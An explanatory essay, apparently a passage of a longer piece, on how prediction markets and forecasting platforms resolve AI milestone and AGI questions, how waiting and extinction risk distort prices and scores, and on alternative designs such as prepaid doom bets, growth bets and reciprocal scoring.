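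Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% to a version that allowed attempts until the end of the year. He wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, but that it would not be crazy. In that case, the market would probably have paid out on YES even though Christiano thought the two had been predicting different events.

That situation never arose. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong post with the companies' statements, both systems worked within the contest's time limits. Olympiad graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own. The Manifold price had been about 85% earlier in the year and was around 40% just before the news, then jumped to 93%. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported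 that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". The market's rules allowed it to resolve on Christiano's confirmation alone, without Yudkowsky's.

On December 9, 2024, Manifold resolved a separate version of this market, which offered sweepstakes prizes, as "N/A" because its criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes. This happened seven months before the medals and did not affect who won the bet.

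The result settled the bet but was weaker evidence about AI than either man might have expected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's six problems were easy or medium by olympiad standards, which had happened only once before since 2000. AI systems could already solve problems of that difficulty. The sixth was extremely hard, and neither company's system solved it. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which was the sixth under the rule used to identify it. That forecast did better than the one on gold. He had written in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his views less.

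### The same medals on other markets

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to NO on July 29. This is consistent with the other market, since the medal-winning systems were experimental and outsiders could not have used them before the contest. A trader disputed the resolution, citing a paper that reported gold-level answers from a public model, but the creator rejected this evidence because the researchers had given the model hints. He argued that once solutions are online, people can steer a model toward them without meaning to. He promised to repay YES bettors double their lost winnings if someone found a prompting method that worked on the 2025 problems and again on those of 2026.

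Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, asked whether "any AI gets a gold medal" at the olympiad by the end of 2025. For a yes, the website of either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, which both run their own competitions, had to show that an AI had won. A trader on Manifold pointed out that the Grand Challenge requires developers to open-source their model before the olympiad, which neither OpenAI nor DeepMind did. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, shows YES shares selling for a tenth of a cent near the end, after about $1 million of trading, so traders were almost certain of a no five months after the two companies had announced gold-medal scores.

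Those traders were probably right about the rules. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls the medals unofficial, and only students can enter the olympiad. But anyone who bet YES after reading only the question's title would have lost their whole stake. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on similar sources: the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the other prize.

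Polymarket kept the same two websites for its 2026 market. In June, YES traded at 82 cents on Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. In July, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores of 42 from official graders, yet by August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed a chance of only 15–22%. Traders may have realized that neither website would certify these results, but with only about $10,000 traded in all, a few people could have moved the price that far.

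### How the AGI questions have aged

Metaculus's weakly general AI question relies on tests that its author, Anthony, chose in January 2020. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
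- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, has argued that only the Atari test remains. This is a reasonable judgment of what AI can do, but it is doubtful under the written criteria. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so no system can win it now. The phrase "of the type" allows Metaculus to accept a substitute, but someone has to decide whether five-minute conversations like GPT-4.5's are close enough.

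The SAT condition has a less obvious flaw. Language models learn from a large part of the public web, where practice exams are common, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail because its training data included more than ten exams. Outsiders can rarely check this, since companies seldom publish their training data. The limit was presumably meant to rule out memorization, but it may also rule out most of the systems that the question is about.

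The Atari test has become an obstacle for a different reason. Few laboratories still run Montezuma's Revenge, which researchers used to value because its rewards are so rare that random play hardly ever finds one. A company that sells a coding assistant gains little by spending time on it. The question could therefore stay open for years because nobody has tried, and its median date would partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to try.

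Some criteria of the general AI question, which a Manifold mirror copies from Metaculus, are more flexible. The two-hour Turing test must allow images and audio as well as text. The robotics test requires a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, "or the equivalent". On a set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the system needs at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

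APPS came out in 2021, after the question had opened, so Metaculus must have changed the criteria while people were already forecasting. Such a change can repair a bad test, but it also means the earliest forecasts were about a somewhat different event. Data sets that don't change keep their errors. If more than a quarter of one subject's answer key were wrong, a system that got every question right would score below the 75% mark.

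The general question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes every test, or its developers can state credibly that it would. If neither happens, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can decide by majority vote. A credible statement from the developers avoids the Atari problem, because no one has to build the model car, but it requires trusting a company with an interest in the answer. The statement must also address these particular tests, so a company's announcement that it had achieved AGI would not by itself resolve the question.

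### Which method holds up best?

A trusted judge, as used in the olympiad bet, has worked best of the methods tried so far. Christiano could rule on points no one had foreseen in 2022, and he published his rulings before he knew the result, so they could not favor either side. He also conceded a bet he had lost. But the olympiad bet ran for less than four years and involved no money, and Christiano was still around and willing to answer traders' questions. One trader warned against putting much weight on markets about how other people will settle a bet, unless traders accept that the answer will depend heavily on "vibes".

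A question that runs to 2060 can't rely on one person being available to judge it. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules handle this better than Metaculus's because they specify who replaces a missing committee member and whose views the replacement should represent. The criteria for Metaculus's general AI question name no successor to the question's author, who also picks the other two panelists. An expert panel can correct for an outdated test, but forecasters have to guess today what three people, two of them still unknown, will consider good enough.

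Questions also need backups for the sources they name. The Manifold market on the first model to pass allows an "equivalent test" if Long Bets no longer exists, and lets moderators decide if the answer is unclear. This protects traders if the website shuts down, though they might then argue about what counts as equivalent. Both of Polymarket's sources still existed, but neither was responsible for checking what the companies announced. Before naming a source, a question writer should consider whether it would report the event at all.

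Exact tests are still worth writing, because without them forecasters cannot tell what they are predicting. The tests would stay usable longer if the question's author also recorded what each one was meant to measure, as Kapor and Kurzweil did by tying amendments to Turing's purpose. An administrator could then replace the Atari game with another test of learning from little experience. Somebody also has to pay for the testing. A single session under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules takes at least 72 hours of interviews, and neither of Metaculus's AGI questions includes funding to run its tests.

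## Why forecast carefully if the reward comes late or never?

A stake in a long bet can't earn anything elsewhere until the bet ends. Gwern worked out what this capital lock-up costs on Long Bets. Suppose a bettor has $1 to give to charity in t years. In a stock index fund it might grow by 7% a year, to 1.07^t dollars. In a Long Bet it goes into the foundation's cautious fund, which Gwern guessed might return 3%. The winner's charity gets both stakes, so a bettor with a chance p of winning expects to give 2p × 1.03^t. The bet therefore beats the index fund only if

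2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t, which means p > ½ × (1.07/1.03)^t.

The probability of winning, p, has to be at least 0.54 for a two-year bet and about 0.73 for a ten-year bet. After a little over 18 years it would have to exceed 1, so even a bettor certain to win would do better with the index fund. Gwern thought 3% growth was optimistic, because the foundation keeps half of what the stakes earn. With no growth, the limit would be about ten years.

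The Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs for 27 years, and for that period the formula requires a 1.4 probability of winning, which is impossible. On Gwern's assumptions, $10,000 in an index fund would grow to about $62,000, while the charity of a bettor who was certain to win would receive about $44,000, so raising money for charity can't have been a good reason to make the bet.

### How waiting distorts a market price

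Market traders can choose their odds, but they also give up the return their money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a trader could earn 7% a year elsewhere and thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, while the market price is 30%. A NO share costs 70 cents and, by the trader's estimate, will pay 95 cents on average. The same 70 cents invested elsewhere would grow to $1.38 over the ten years, so the trader doesn't buy the share.

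If a dollar paid at resolution is worth δ dollars today, a trader who believes the probability is q will buy YES only below δq and NO only above 1 − δ(1 − q). With q at 5% and δ at about 0.51, those limits are 2.5% and 52%, and the trader won't correct any price between them. For a three-year market, with δ at about 0.82, the limits are 4% and 22%. This assumes the trader holds the shares until resolution. A trader who expects to sell sooner would act on smaller errors.

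When an event looks unlikely, NO shares are expensive, and correcting a price that is too high ties up more money than correcting one that is too low. The reverse is true for likely events, so unlikely events end up overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a study by Page and Clemen that found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former real-money exchange.

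Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, but they started too recently for anyone to compare long markets with and without it. Maresca simulated the comparison using language models as traders. The markets lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest, and the traders had the same information in every version. Without interest, they put 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets and 17% into the two-year ones. Interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy.

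The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, much less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found. This may be partly because real traders know less about distant events, a factor that Maresca's design ruled out. But language models may also trade more rationally than people do, and two years is short compared with the wait for the AGI questions to resolve. The result is better evidence that paying interest attracts traders than that long-range prices are nearly right without it.

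### Manifold's loans

Mana can't be invested in an index fund, but traders who tie it up until 2030 can't use it in a market that resolves next week. To free up some of that mana, Manifold lets users claim a free loan each day worth 1–3% of their positions, according to its *FAQ*. When a market resolves or they sell their shares, the site deducts the loan from the proceeds. Paying subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year, which makes sense only for quick trades.

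The blog post *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans can't fully solve the problem of delayed payouts. In its example, a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting makes a fair M100 bet on a coin flip that pays out in a week. The delay costs the trader M6.8. Daily loans of 1% of the remaining stake reduce the loss to M6.6, while daily interest of 1% would reduce it to M0.07.

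The one-week example understates how much loans help on long markets, because only 7% of the stake comes back in a week. Without caps, the same loans would reduce the loss on a ten-year bet from M49 to about M2 for a trader who discounts by 7% a year. But Manifold caps a free user's total loans at their equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe) and loans on any one market at 5% of that equity.

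These caps matter to the site's most active traders. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one of them said they had M126,000 in loans and a net worth of M121,000, and couldn't take a likely 5% return on a three-year market. Another pointed out that a cap on total loans pushes people towards short-term markets, where they can reuse the same loan sooner. Manifold had just tried paying 5% annual interest on positions but stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

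### What Metaculus pays, and when

Metaculus forecasters spend time on their forecasts but don't have to lock up any money. Their scores are based on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with its Baseline score, a rescaled version on which 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points for entering 80%, but only 21 for entering 90%.

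A proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily make research worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten reported complaints about Metaculus's old points system, which was proper but, on many questions, gave points even to a forecaster who was as wrong as possible. Metaculus has since replaced it. The newer Peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question, so the average is always zero and users gain only by doing better than others.

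Timing is a bigger problem for the AGI questions. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, users could exploit a question such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve early only as a yes, so they could enter a high probability at first and lower it later.

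The rule is sound, but it reduces the rewards for long questions. The general AI question opened in August 2020. In February 2025, Metaculus listed its closing date as December 24, 2199, and later moved it to 2080. If the question resolved in April 2030, the median forecast as of December 6, 2026, forecasters would have earned scores for about 5% of the period ending in 2199, or about a sixth of the one ending in 2080. As of July 2025, Anthony's weakly general AI question was due to close on January 1, 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, a forecaster who had averaged 90 points since it opened would finish with about 4.

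Accuracy medals take even longer. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* explains that a question counts towards the medals for the period in which it was due to close, even if it resolves early. Otherwise, optimists could seem more accurate than they are for years. Suppose ten questions will each resolve to yes this week or to no in five years, with equal chances. Somebody who enters 99% on all of them will have a perfect record next week and a terrible one five years later. Under this rule, the general AI question can't count towards an accuracy medal until 2080 at the earliest. Under the closing date it had in February 2025, it couldn't have counted until 2199.

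Metaculus gives annual medals for comments, based on upvotes, and for writing questions, based on how many people forecast on them that year. Someone who writes a popular AGI question, or upvoted comments on it, can therefore earn credit every year, but an accurate forecaster gets nothing comparable until the question resolves.

### When nobody is left to pay

Forecasters who think AGI might kill everyone have a further problem. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive by a certain date. Let p be the forecaster's probability that it will, and d the probability that AGI, if it does arrive by then, kills everyone before the reward is of any use. There are three possible outcomes:

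- AGI arrives and people survive, with probability p(1 − d).
- AGI arrives and kills everyone, with probability pd.
- AGI doesn't arrive by the date, with probability 1 − p.

A forecaster who cares only about the reward can ignore extinction, because no answer earns anything in that case. The other two outcomes have a combined probability of 1 − pd, and AGI's share of it is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

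Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p and that, if it happens, there is a probability d that it causes a catastrophe the forecaster won't survive. If the forecaster cares about the score only in cases where they survive, a proper scoring rule gives them the best expected score for entering p(1 − d)/(1 − pd) instead of p. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With d = 0.9, it falls to about 0.09. The same applies to market traders, since losing money also matters only to survivors. A price of 44% could come from traders who believe the probability is 44% and expect no catastrophe, or from traders who believe it is 50% and think the event would carry a 20% chance of one.

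The formula assumes that everyone survives if AGI doesn't arrive, and that the forecaster cares only about the reward. If several good years passed between AGI and a catastrophe, d would be smaller because YES traders could collect and enjoy their winnings.

The distortion is much weaker on Metaculus's two AGI questions, because they ask for a date. They stay open until AGI arrives or the closing date passes, and the risk of extinction affects early and late arrivals alike. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before the question closes, with d at 0.2 whenever it arrives. The best median to enter is then the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 51% chance of having arrived, instead of 50%. The shift towards later dates is larger for someone who thinks early AGI would be more dangerous than late AGI.

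Reputation and honesty also weaken the effect. Other people can see a forecaster's comments and arguments now, and someone who wants to warn the public has no reason to understate the danger. On Metaculus, these motives probably outweigh a small difference in a score that may not arrive for decades.

On questions about extinction itself, forecasters have only such motives to be careful. Nobody can be rewarded for a correct yes, so the best-scoring answer is always the lowest allowed, which on Metaculus is 0.1%. Market prices are no more informative. YES shares are worthless to anyone who buys them to hold, but their price need not fall to zero. In a ten-year market, a trader who could earn 7% a year elsewhere has no reason to buy NO while the YES price is below 49%, even if certain that humanity will survive.

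### Bets that pay before the end

One solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan (2017) published the terms:

- The world has not ended if any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface.
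- Caplan also wins if a person in control of an AGI ends the world on purpose.
- Caplan's heirs can collect the money, and Yudkowsky's main heir owes it if they inherited more than $200 from him.

Prepayment lets the pessimist enjoy the money whether or not the world ends, but the odds are hard to interpret. Doubling the money in 13 years is a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since no loan is repaid after the world ends. The comparison seems right, because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that, however likely doom is. We therefore can't infer a probability of extinction from the terms. Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into the bet, which he had proposed half-jokingly to make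 use of Caplan's habit of winning bets and his own habit of losing them.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second wager on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. Few lenders charge that much, so Colbourn probably had a reason other than cheap credit, such as showing that he is sincere. The optimist in such a bet also has to trust that someone who expected to be dead by 2030 will have kept enough money to pay.

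Another approach is to bet on something that should happen before the end. While arguing with Yudkowsky over the olympiad bet, Christiano offered to bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won early if the end looked too close to leave time for four such years, for example if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano admitted that it was unsatisfying to pay out only just before the end, on rather arbitrary conditions.

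The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) are simpler. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% chance of fast growth. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The bet settles as soon as official figures show this, and the stakes rise with inflation. Nobody has to lock up money in the meantime, but payment therefore depends on the bettors' honor.

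Neither growth bet covers a catastrophe that comes without a boom first. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet by Caplan that covers some of those cases. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky could collect after an economic collapse, but not after human extinction.

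Short-term proxy questions work on the same principle. Forecasters predict a benchmark result or a company's revenue next year and get their scores soon afterwards. It is hard, though, to find questions whose answers should change anyone's mind about the distant event. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. Yudkowsky and Christiano also struggled to find clear disagreements that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky's defenders argue that the destination can be easier to predict than the route. In their example, people could use physics to predict that a rocket would one day reach the Moon, but not what rockets would look like in five years. If so, a bad record on proxies is only weak evidence against a long-range forecast, but anyone whose forecasts keep failing could use the same defense.

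### Rewards that don't depend on the answer

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, each person's best guess at the truth is also their best guess at that median. The organizers can pay immediately, so neither delay nor extinction reduces the reward.

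The obvious risk is that everyone settles on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work. But if one of them always does the research, and the other two know this, those two have to do it too to win.

In a randomized experiment on questions whose answers later became known, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. They largely agreed with one another, and the researchers judge that the forecasters' ranking of the policies held up in hindsight.

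Neither study tested questions on which a whole group might be wrong for decades. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had a median of 2060 for AGI. A superforecaster who privately expected AGI in 2035 would have done best under reciprocal scoring against other superforecasters by answering about 2060. Karger and colleagues recognize this danger and rely on choosing forecasters with good records, but nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as AGI questions require.

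*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to people who forecast one after another. Each person sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. If that chance is 2%, the market ends after 50 forecasts on average. The final forecast is then used in place of the true outcome, because the last person has seen the most information. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else earns more the further they moved the forecast towards the final one. Someone who raised it from 30% to 50% would score +0.17 if the market ended at 60% and −0.17 if it ended at 20%.

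Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs, differ only in the evidence they have seen, and have evidence that is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. AGI forecasters plainly don't meet these assumptions. They read the same news and often disagree because they started from different views. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) adds the concerns that traders must not care about the outcome and that the last trader has a great deal of power.

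There is little experimental evidence on self-resolving markets. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) covers one experiment in which they were as accurate as ordinary markets and another in which they were slightly worse. It also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payouts, so this doesn't show that self-resolving markets work.

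Interest rates may already reflect a forecast of AGI. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save. If enough of them saved less and borrowed more, real interest rates would rise. As a rough guide, if savers came to expect a 2% annual chance of extinction, real rates would rise by about two percentage points. An investor who expected this could bet against long-term bonds today and profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without waiting for AGI or for anyone to define it.

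But interest rates are an imprecise guide to what investors believe about AI. Expecting either explosive growth or extinction would push rates up, and so does heavy government borrowing. Low rates might mean that investors have considered AGI and dismissed it, or that they have never thought about it. Individual behavior is also hard to interpret. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Some pessimists may be unable to find a lender, and anyone less than certain of doom has to consider repaying the debt if the world survives.
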